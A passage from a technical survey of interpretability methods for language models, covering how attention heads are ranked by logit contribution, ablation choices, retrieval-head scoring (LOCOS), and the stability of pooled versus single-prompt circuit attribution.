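The mean-logit heads did much worse here. Reversing them left 0.76 of the colour words and slightly raised the number of sentiment and quantity words.

When Basile and colleagues suppressed colours, the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". Promoting quantities changed a caption about two women walking dogs to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The added numbers may be wrong, and CIDEr is a weak check of their accuracy.

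Changing the heads in opposite directions also shows whether they promote or suppress the words, which explained variance does not. Reversing the selected heads removed the words and amplifying the same heads added more, so the heads as a group must mostly promote the words.

### Scoring a head by the answer it retrieves

A word list is no use when every prompt has its own answer, such as when a model looks up a fact in a long document. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) proposes a score called LOCOS for this case. It extends the answer contribution by accounting for where in the text the contribution comes from.

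The main test is NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares few words with it. Suppose the sentence places someone called Yuki next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in France. A head might attend to "Tower" and push the model's output towards "Yuki". An earlier score for retrieval heads would miss this, because it counts only cases where the token a head attends to most is also the token the model writes next. On that earlier score, the best head gets 0.97 on texts from which the model can copy the answer, but 0.03 on NoLiMa.

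LOCOS starts from the split by source token described in the section on attribution. For the answer token $y$, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j=A_{j}\;u_y\cdot W_OW_V x_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$. If the relevant sentence $R$ has $m$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, the head's score at that step is

$$s=\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j-\frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j\notin R}\phi_j .$$

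The factor $m/(N-m)$ scales the rest of the text down to the length of the relevant sentence, so a head that adds the same amount $c$ from every position scores $mc-mc=0$.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented but typical numbers. In a text of 3,000 tokens, the relevant sentence has 12 tokens and contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting 0.23 from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The head ranks high even though more than nine-tenths of its contribution to "Yuki" comes from outside the relevant sentence. LOCOS thus measures how concentrated the contribution is in that sentence, rather than what share of it comes from there.

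The final score is the average of $s$ over every step at which the model writes a correct answer token, across all prompts that it answers well enough. Each step counts equally, so answers with more tokens have more weight. Prompts that the model gets wrong are excluded, so the ranking can't identify heads that fetch the wrong information.

### Removing the top-ranked retrieval heads

Gema and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads in six models and tested each model on 800 new NoLiMa prompts. They measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one by ROUGE-L, which is 0 when they share no words. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled, 0.321 with the top 5 LOCOS heads disabled, and 0.000 with the top 50 disabled. Disabling the top 50 heads from the earlier attention-based ranking lowered the score to 0.292 when the ranking came from texts that allow copying, and to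 0.337 when it came from NoLiMa. Disabling random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402.

LOCOS differs from the earlier score in what it measures at each position and in how it combines the positions. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $A_j$ and kept everything else the same. This attention-only version does much better than the earlier score, so the comparison between positions accounts for a good part of the improvement.

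| Model | Heads disabled | ROUGE-L, LOCOS | ROUGE-L, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS also found more damaging heads in Gemma-3-12B, and the two versions were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the other version did better at both 20 and 50 heads. Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS was misjudging heads that act through later layers, so they added a tuned-lens correction to $\phi_j$. The correction closed much of the gap at large numbers of heads but did worse than plain LOCOS at small numbers. They conclude that attention carries information about this model's heads that neither version of the write-based score captures consistently. Using what a head writes makes the ranking more reliable across models, but ranking by where it attends sometimes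 works as well or better.

The heads also seem to matter for tasks other than NoLiMa. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. Across six models and these two benchmarks, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 cases. Disabling the heads chosen by the earlier attention-based score did more damage on MuSiQue in both Gemma models and in OLMo. Disabling LOCOS heads also lowered scores on texts that allow copying in five of the six models, so the heads aren't specific to questions that require interpretation.

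Performance on simple arithmetic and on recall of well-known facts stayed near normal. Gema and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads are specific to retrieval, but the way they disabled the heads may exaggerate the contrast.

### What the interventions take away

Write a head's output as $h=\mu+\delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over a reference dataset and $\delta$ is what varies with the input. Common interventions change the residual stream by different amounts:

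| Intervention | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace by the mean | $\mu$ | $-\delta$ |
| Replace by zero | $0$ | $-(\mu+\delta)$ |
| Reverse the sign | $-(\mu+\delta)$ | $-2(\mu+\delta)$ |
| Multiply by 5 | $5(\mu+\delta)$ | $+4(\mu+\delta)$ |

Reversing a head's sign removes its output and adds the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the model scores "blue" 1.5 higher than the next-best word, and one head contributes 1 to that margin. Setting the head to zero leaves a margin of 0.5, so the caption still contains "blue". Reversing the head's sign changes the margin to −0.5, and "blue" disappears from the caption. The Head Pursuit experiments therefore show that the selected heads can steer the output, but not that the model needs them to produce a colour or a country.

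Replacing a head's output with its mean is a gentler test than setting it to zero, but it can fail to separate important heads from the rest. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies the heads that reasoning models acquire in later training, found in pilot tests that this method often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper uses zeros instead, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when they are removed completely.

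Gema and colleagues call their method mean ablation, but they replace the head's query vector with an average query rather than replacing its output. The head still produces output, but the positions it attends to no longer depend on the content of the current token, and its attention spreads roughly evenly over the text. In a text of 3,000 tokens, uniform attention gives a 12-token sentence 0.4 per cent of the weight, so the head loses nearly all of the relevant sentence. In an arithmetic question of 15 tokens, each token still gets almost 7 per cent. The intervention is therefore much milder on short prompts, and the factual and arithmetic questions the model could still answer are all short. Ablating random heads caused little damage even on long texts, so length can't explain the collapse on NoLiMa. It could explain part of the difference between tasks, and placing the arithmetic questions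 at the end of a long unrelated text would test this.

Simple coding errors can also ruin a ranking. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that was supposed to remove single heads from GPT-2 small. The program set a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output to zero, but the output matrix had already mixed the heads, so each slice contained contributions from all of them. Huang compared this program with a correct version on a task that requires copying a sequence of words. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and no head appeared in the top five of both.

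### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads whose outputs raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them will tend to lower that logit, whatever else the heads do. The model would get worse, but that wouldn't show that the heads find facts in the text, because disabling any heads that raise the answer's logit might do the same damage.

Gema and colleagues ran a control experiment on the 50 heads that LOCOS ranks lowest, all of which have negative scores in every model. They interpret the negative scores as a large contribution to the answer that comes mostly from outside the relevant sentence. Disabling these heads left ROUGE-L near its normal level, about the same as disabling random heads. They conclude that a large contribution to the answer isn't enough, and that it has to come from the relevant sentence.

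This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can get a negative score in two ways. A head that adds 1 from the relevant sentence and a scaled 3 from the rest of the text scores −2, even though it pushes up the answer. A head that adds −2 from the relevant sentence and nothing from elsewhere also scores −2, but it pushes the answer down, so disabling it should help the model. Gema and colleagues mention heads of this kind in their derivation. Also, a few scores are large and positive while most of the rest are near zero, so the bottom heads may simply do less than the top ones.

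The intervention may also have barely disabled the heads it was meant to test, because a head that gathers its contribution from across the text can keep much of it when its attention is made even. A stricter control would zero the outputs of heads that contribute as much to the answer in total as the top heads do but have a contrast near zero.

Other results in the same paper are better evidence against the objection. The attention-only ranking doesn't use the answer's token direction, but disabling its top 50 heads still lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.401 to 0.148. The researchers also didn't use MuSiQue or BABILong to choose heads, yet that model's scores on both fell sharply. So the evidence that these heads matter for using long texts is fairly good, at least in the Qwen3 models, although the bottom-ranked heads add little to that evidence.

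### Late layers and random controls

The answer contribution counts only direct effects, so it favours late layers. In the three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values all lie in the last quarter of the network (layers 29 to 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B). In Gemma-3-12B, however, the top ten range from layer 0 to layer 47 of 48.

Gema and colleagues applied the tuned-lens correction to Gemma-3-27B to test whether the bias causes high scores to concentrate in late layers. High scores stayed in layers 35 to 60, and the correction revealed two heads in layer 11 that plain LOCOS had missed. Activation patching on two models also favoured the upper layers, although it mostly picked different heads. The late concentration therefore seems partly real, but the correction is linear, so it cannot recover a contribution that depends on a later MLP layer.

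The concentration of selected heads in late layers also affects the choice of random heads for comparison. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 study of how models use earlier steps of their reasoning, likewise selected more heads from late layers. It therefore drew as many control heads from each layer as it had selected there, because otherwise a difference between the two sets could come from their layers alone. When more than half of a layer's heads are selected, too few unselected heads remain to match them. With 512 heads selected, this happened in some late layers, so the control set had to include some of the selected heads.

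Basile and colleagues matched their control heads by layer, while Gema and colleagues drew theirs from the whole network. If the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B are as tightly clustered as the top ten groups, they make up about a quarter of all heads in those six layers. Disabling a random quarter of the heads in those layers might do considerably more damage than disabling 50 random heads spread across all 36 layers.

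In Huang's corrected experiment, matching made only a small difference. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 sets of each kind and computed a p-value as

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

where $k$ of the $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads. With the ten random sets in the Head Pursuit experiments, the smallest possible value is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The largest effects there, such as the near-total loss on traffic signs, hardly need a significance test, but many of the smaller ones do.

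Ranking heads directly by the damage they cause avoids the preference for late layers. Removing every head separately is slow, so Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set random subsets of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy each time. They then estimated the effect $x_j$ of each head by solving

$$\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\big\|y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\big\|^2+\lambda\|x\|_1 ,$$

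where $y$ holds the $M$ measured accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the normal accuracy, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$. The last term pushes most effects to zero. This is sparse recovery again, but with heads in place of words. It needed up to 50 times fewer runs than removing heads one by one, and removing the top five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60 per cent.

The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up. Backup heads violate this assumption. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both has a large effect. The method also measures how much a head matters without showing what it writes, so it complements a lens-based ranking more than it replaces one.

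### The choice of words

A ranking by mean logit or explained variance also depends on the word list. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection of heads, and this may have happened with textures. Reversing 16 heads hardly affected the naming of textures, and they suggest that many heads can perform this task. But texture names such as "crosshatched" usually span several tokens, so the list probably contained word fragments, and the ranking may have missed the heads that matter.

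Researchers could check a word list by splitting it in half, ranking the heads with each half and comparing the two rankings. The toxicity experiment comes closest to this check, because it counted words that were not used to rank the heads. Ranking by answer contribution needs no word list, but it requires a known answer to every prompt, which rules out topics such as sentiment in free text.

### Damage outside the target

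Removing any important head harms many tasks, so a drop on the target task is hard to interpret without a comparison. In Gemma3-12B's captions, reversing 32 random heads removed 73 per cent of colour words, while reversing the 32 top colour heads removed none. The colour-word count alone is misleading here, because reversing the random heads cut caption quality to a quarter of its normal value, and broken captions contain few colour words. Reversing the colour heads also lowered quality, to 0.68. Basile and colleagues found that eight heads usually worked better than 16 or 32 in this model and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

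Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ranked the attention heads of a classifier that detects malicious prompts by the logit projection, by the size of each head's contribution to the residual stream, and by a combination of the two. They then removed the six heads that the logit projection ranked highest on correctly classified harmless prompts. The classifier recognised 47 more harmless prompts but missed 273 more attacks, which suggests that these heads mattered mainly for detecting attacks. Removing the top-ranked heads lowered the F1 score by only 0.007 to 0.015 under all three rankings, and neither the projection nor the combination did the most damage for both kinds of prompt.

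A measure of specificity can be unstable. Huang subtracted the damage on arithmetic from the damage on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the top five heads, against an average of 0.011 for random sets ($p=0.078$). In a larger run with 500 examples, it shrank to 0.056 ($p=0.274$). The heads reliably mattered for copying, but Huang couldn't show that they mattered specifically for copying. Huang measured damage in log-probabilities because GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Similarly, the ROUGE-L of 0.000 in Qwen3-8B couldn't reveal any further damage.

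Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a stricter rule to three models, including the version of Mistral-7B that Basile and colleagues used. The rule scored each head by the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, it produced a set of five heads that mainly affected the target task.

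In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. This suggested that the heads signaled which operation to perform. If so, copying their outputs from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control copy from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The heads therefore carried general information about the prompt and no usable instruction to add.

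## Aggregate rankings compared with single-example attribution

Suppose three heads make the following contributions to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one on four prompts:

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

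Component B contributes most on the first prompt, A on the second and fourth, and C on the third. A and B tie on mean contribution, A has the highest median, and C has the highest mean absolute value but the lowest mean.

Of these summaries, only the mean adds up across heads. The three means sum to 2, the average of the total contributions on the four prompts (10, −2, 4 and −4). But the mean hides the difference between A, which helps every time, and B, which helps once and hurts once. It also makes C look irrelevant, although C shifts the result by 3 on every prompt.

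The mean absolute value shows the size of C's effect but not its direction, so a head that contributed −3 every time would get the same score. Squaring the contributions before averaging gives more weight to large values and puts B slightly ahead of C. B's median is 0 and would still be 0 if its 6 were 600. Counting first places favours A, with two, but doesn't account for the size of the contributions, and A ranks first on the second prompt with a contribution of only 1.

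Collecting more prompts makes the mean more precise but not more typical of individual prompts. If a dataset of 400 prompts contained each of these four cases 100 times, B's mean would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 1.3, but B's contribution would fall outside that range on all 400 prompts.

### Features that are active at one layer at a time

The same thing happens when researchers pool over tokens to find out where in a network a feature is active. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on one layer each. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the residual streams from all layers for each of several Pythia models, so that the same feature could be active at any layer. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

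For feature $j$ and token $t$, they turned the feature's activations $h_j$ at the different layers into shares that sum to one:

$$P(\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Pooled over tokens, the variance for a feature splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid j)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid t,j)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid t,j]\big).$$

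The first part is the average spread on a single token, and the second is how much the feature's average layer changes from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, the first part made up about 1 per cent of the total. A feature's variance over layers was therefore about a hundred times larger when Lawson and colleagues pooled over tokens than when they looked at one token.

For example, a feature might be active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. The variance of its active layer is then zero on each token but 9 over the pooled tokens, and its average layer is 6, where it is never active.

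The result changed little when the researchers first used tuned-lens maps to bring the layers into similar coordinates. But their autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector and sets the rest to zero. A feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place at the next layer therefore seems to vanish, which may exaggerate how isolated the activity is.

### Consistency across prompts

Researchers can supplement a pooled score with the share of prompts on which the score is positive. Gema and colleagues call this share per-trial consistency and use it with LOCOS, their score for heads that retrieve answers from long texts. In their worked example, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, one head has a pooled score of 3.8 (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 4.5) and scores above zero in 188 of 200 trials, a consistency of 0.94. Another has a pooled score of 0.2 (interval −0.1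 to 0.5) and a consistency of 0.53, so they would not treat it as a reliable retrieval head. In the example with three heads, consistency is 1 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C, which separates the two heads that tie on the mean.

### Heads that matter together but not alone

Gema and colleagues also compared the LOCOS ranking with activation patching. They ran the model on a text in which the relevant sentence was missing or scrambled, inserted one head's activation from a run with the intact sentence, and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to that of the strongest alternative. The two methods shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B.

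Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The overlap is well above chance, but anyone choosing ten heads to study would still get mostly different lists from the two methods. The disagreement is between two measures, not between pooled and single-prompt results. LOCOS measures what a head adds directly to the answer's logit, while patching measures the total effect of restoring one head alone.

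Gema and colleagues conclude that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group, even if few of them matter individually. The ablations of 50 heads support the claim about the group. This pattern can arise when the heads' contributions simply add up. If the model scores the right answer 3.5 above the alternative and 50 heads each contribute 0.1 to that margin, removing one head leaves a margin of 3.4, while removing all 50 leaves −1.5 and changes the answer.

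Heads can also depend on each other. Suppose two heads raise the right answer's margin from 0 to 3, either because one of them is enough or because the model needs both:

| | Remove one head from a normal run | Insert one head into a run with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| Both heads are needed | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

LOCOS ranks several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B highly, but patching does not. Gema and colleagues suggest that parallel paths may compensate for the loss of any one of these heads. That would explain why removing a head has a small effect, but their test inserts a head's activation instead. Insertion should reveal interchangeable heads, though it would miss heads that work only in combination. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that these heads' direct contributions don't survive the later layers.

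### Heads that favour facts or repetition

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) ranked heads on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small preferred the false word on 96 per cent of 10,000 such prompts.

The researchers used direct logit attribution to measure each head's contribution to the false word minus its contribution to the true one, averaged over prompts. Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70 per cent of all the contributions that favoured the true word. Both attend mainly to the false word and lower its logit rather than raise the true word's.

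Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by 5. The share of factual answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. The researchers had tried four multipliers and kept the one that gave the most factual answers.

Two studies from 2025 tested how well these results hold for other prompts and models. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew, but *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement was left out. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, reproduced the main result and then varied the wording. The table gives the true word's share of all answers that were either the true or the false word.

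| Prompt for GPT-2 small | Before boosting the two heads | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine:" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Review:" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate:" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine:", with the second sentence as a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share of factual answers about as much as boosting the heads did. The 94 per cent figure overstates the effect because it excludes answers that were neither word, which made up about a third of the answers to questions after the boost. With those included, the factual share rose from 50 to about 64 per cent.

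The effect of the boost also depended on the prompt's topic. More than half of the original prompts concern vehicles or electronics, where product names usually begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". After the boost, GPT-2 small most often predicted the true word in these two categories and in one for internet and telecommunications, but it still mostly repeated the false word in all the others.

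Campregher, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). In 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name. With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71 per cent of these prompts and on 23 per cent of the rest. The average, weighted by group size, is about 53 per cent, which doesn't describe either group but is close to the 50 per cent that Ortu and colleagues reported.

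In the original prompts, the repeated word was always false, so averages over them also can't distinguish a head that suppresses falsehoods from one that suppresses repetition. Campregher and colleagues put the true word in the first sentence instead. Boosting the same heads in GPT-2 small then reduced correct answers to below 90 per cent at a multiplier of 5 and below 70 per cent at 10. The heads evidently suppress copying in general, which produces facts only when the text to be copied is false.

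Pythia 6.9B has real heads like head C. Head 10 in layer 18 and head 5 in layer 24 have average contributions of 0.00 and 0.03 over the whole dataset, so a ranking by the mean would discard them. But the contributions of head 5 in layer 24 have a standard deviation of 0.78, and the head favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when the answer is a language. In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads varied in strength between categories but not in direction. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads specialise more in larger models, though comparing two models from different families can't establish this.

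The approach worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either the choice between the two words depends on many heads in this model, or the logit lens misses the heads responsible for it.

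### Circuits under resampling and rewording

Many researchers go beyond ranking heads and look for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that carries out a task. One common method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), compares a prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. It scores each connection by multiplying the change in activation by the average gradient of the output along a path between the two inputs. It then averages each connection's scores over a dataset and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

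Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the scores and circuits are. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every connection on each prompt, without the gradient approximation. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient instead of an average along a path, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If such scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the mean, about one prompt in six would have a score with the opposite sign to the mean.

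The circuit comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The last column converts the index into the share of each circuit's connections that the other also contains, assuming the circuits are equal in size.

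| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Connections in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts, with replacement | 0.561 | 72% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Oddly, resampling did more damage than new data, which it is meant to imitate. The datasets may have differed in size or construction, and the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks.

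How scores are pooled across examples can matter more than the data. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, EAP-IG with summed scores produced a circuit of 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A version that used medians and a different method of replacing the excluded activations kept 10 connections. Only 3 of these were among the 28, as implied by the reported overlap index of 0.086. Changing only the replacement method gave 16 connections, all among the 28, so most of the disagreement comes from the median. Yet the circuits of 28 and 10 connections differed from the full model's answers about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the circuits produced with sums and medians overlapped much more, with an index of 0.84.

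*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to a flaw in the EAP-IG formula. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 5. This changes the output by 4, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 4. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

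Wording still affects the result with a better formula. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words), and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Prompts also clustered by template on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

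This does not necessarily conflict with the index of 0.799 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits pooled over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If every dataset contains the same mix of wordings, the pooled circuit can be stable even though each wording uses different connections. Head C, for example, averages zero in every dataset that contains equal numbers of its two kinds of prompt.

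Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In one example, they took a circuit that promotes plural verbs on one prompt and patched it into a run on another prompt, where the model then favoured singular verbs. They also examined models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping these would reuse one circuit for all templates. Circuits in these models overlapped more across templates, but they also overlapped more across tasks. The experiments use small models and simple tasks, so it is still an open question whether complete circuits are unattainable in large models.

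### Tracing one prompt at a time

If circuits differ between prompts, one option is to find a circuit for each prompt. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts at the model's prediction and works backwards, keeping only the most important vectors and connections. This method takes a single run of the model and uses attribution instead of patching, so it needs no altered version of the prompt. Researchers can apply it to any prediction in ordinary text, not just to prompts built from a template.

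They then compared the routes from many predictions. In Llama 2, some heads were important almost everywhere, such as those that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a split word. Other components specialised in code or multilingual text. An average over mixed text would favour the heads that are important almost everywhere.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces why each head attends where it does, also from a single run. The prompts were sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The circuits for single prompts formed clear clusters, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. In a test with four languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often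 specific to one language. A ranking of heads would not show these differences, because a head can be equally important in two clusters and have a different function in each.

Attribution on one example still needs a baseline. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a test with a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction, and eight user questions, each depending on one of those instructions. For every question, the researchers compute each paragraph's share of the attribution and subtract the share it receives when the user asks for something neutral. Without this step, a paragraph that receives a large share regardless of the question would look relevant to all eight.

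Shares and ratios also become unstable when the total is small. On the second prompt in the opening example, the contributions add up to −2, so C's share is 150 per cent and A's is −50 per cent.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a common measure of circuit quality. Let $Q$ be the change in the model's output between the altered prompt and the original, and $Q'$ the change that the circuit alone reproduces. The error is

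$$U=\Big|1-\frac{Q'}{Q}\Big|.$$

If the circuit is off by 0.02, the relative error is 0.04 when $Q$ is 0.5 and 20 when $Q$ is 0.001. One tested prompt had a relative error of about 20, while most prompts with the same template had low ones. Prompts with a small $Q$ tended to have large relative errors but small absolute ones, so the extreme values came mostly from dividing by $Q$. The absolute error is therefore safer for comparing prompts.

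### Matching the method to the purpose

**Predicting a group intervention.** Someone who plans to change the same heads on every prompt needs a pooled score, because the intervention can't adapt to each prompt. The mean is the natural choice if the goal is to change the average logit difference and the heads affect the logits mostly directly. The mean can fail if the goal is to change answers. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 2 on all four prompts in the opening example. Removing A lowers the margin to 1 on every prompt and changes no answers. Removing B makes one answer wrong, and removing C, whose mean is zero, makes two wrong.

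The prediction also holds only for a similar mix of prompts, as the experiments on facts and repetition showed. Wu and colleagues suggest comparing the circuits for different templates before relying on an intervention. The more the circuits differ, the less likely the intervention is to work on a new wording.

The pooled ranking provides at most a list of candidate components for explaining a single output. On the third prompt, C explains most of the preference for the right answer, but averaging the signed contributions would not identify it. Measuring direct contributions on that prompt and then patching the heads that stand out gives a better explanation. This doesn't show whether C would do the same on another prompt, and on the fourth it does the opposite.

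Ranking heads by their mean contribution can miss a head that matters only on rare prompts. A head that contributes 10 on one prompt in a thousand and nothing on the others has a mean of 0.01, so it would rank below a head that contributes 0.02 on every prompt. Ranking by the largest contribution finds the rare head if the data include a prompt on which it contributes. A random sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

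The largest value is also sensitive to noise. A model with 1,000 heads and 3,000 prompts yields three million contributions. If they varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 5, so a contribution of 10 would stand out but one of 4 would not. Testing the head on new prompts of the same kind helps rule out chance.

### Combining pooled and single-prompt results

The easiest improvement is to report the standard deviation along with the mean. It is 0 for A and 3 for both B and C, which shows that the mean describes only A well. A plot of the individual contributions is more useful because it also shows that B's spread comes mostly from one prompt, while C alternates between two values.

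Grouping prompts before pooling can explain some of the spread. Suppose prompts 1 and 3 use one template and prompts 2 and 4 another:

| Head | Mean, first template | Mean, second template | Variance between templates | Variance within templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 9 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same split of the variance as the study of multilayer autoencoders. The template fully accounts for C's behaviour, so two rankings, one for each template, would describe it correctly. The template leaves more than half of B's variance unexplained, and someone would have to look at the first prompt to find out why.

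Templates and topics are convenient groups because researchers know them in advance. Clustering prompts by their contributions, or by their circuits as Franco and colleagues do, can reveal unexpected groups, but it can also produce groups that aren't real. If a head's contributions are pure noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1, sorting the prompts by sign gives two groups with means of about 0.8 and −0.8. Researchers can check for this by forming the groups from some of the heads and testing whether the other heads' contributions also differ between them. They can also form the groups from a separate run on reworded prompts and test whether the contributions in the original run differ.

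Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8, well above the 0.561 in their own tests. The index treats all connections alike, so a circuit with a stable core can still score badly if its peripheral connections change. For a ranking of heads, reporting how often each head reaches the top ten is more informative. A head that does so in 98 of 100 resamples is a safer choice for further study than one that does so in 55, even if both are in the top ten on the full dataset.

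If the ranking is supposed to hold for new wordings, the resampling should draw whole templates rather than single prompts. A dataset with only one template, like the original "Redefine" prompts, can't be used to estimate how much the ranking varies between templates.
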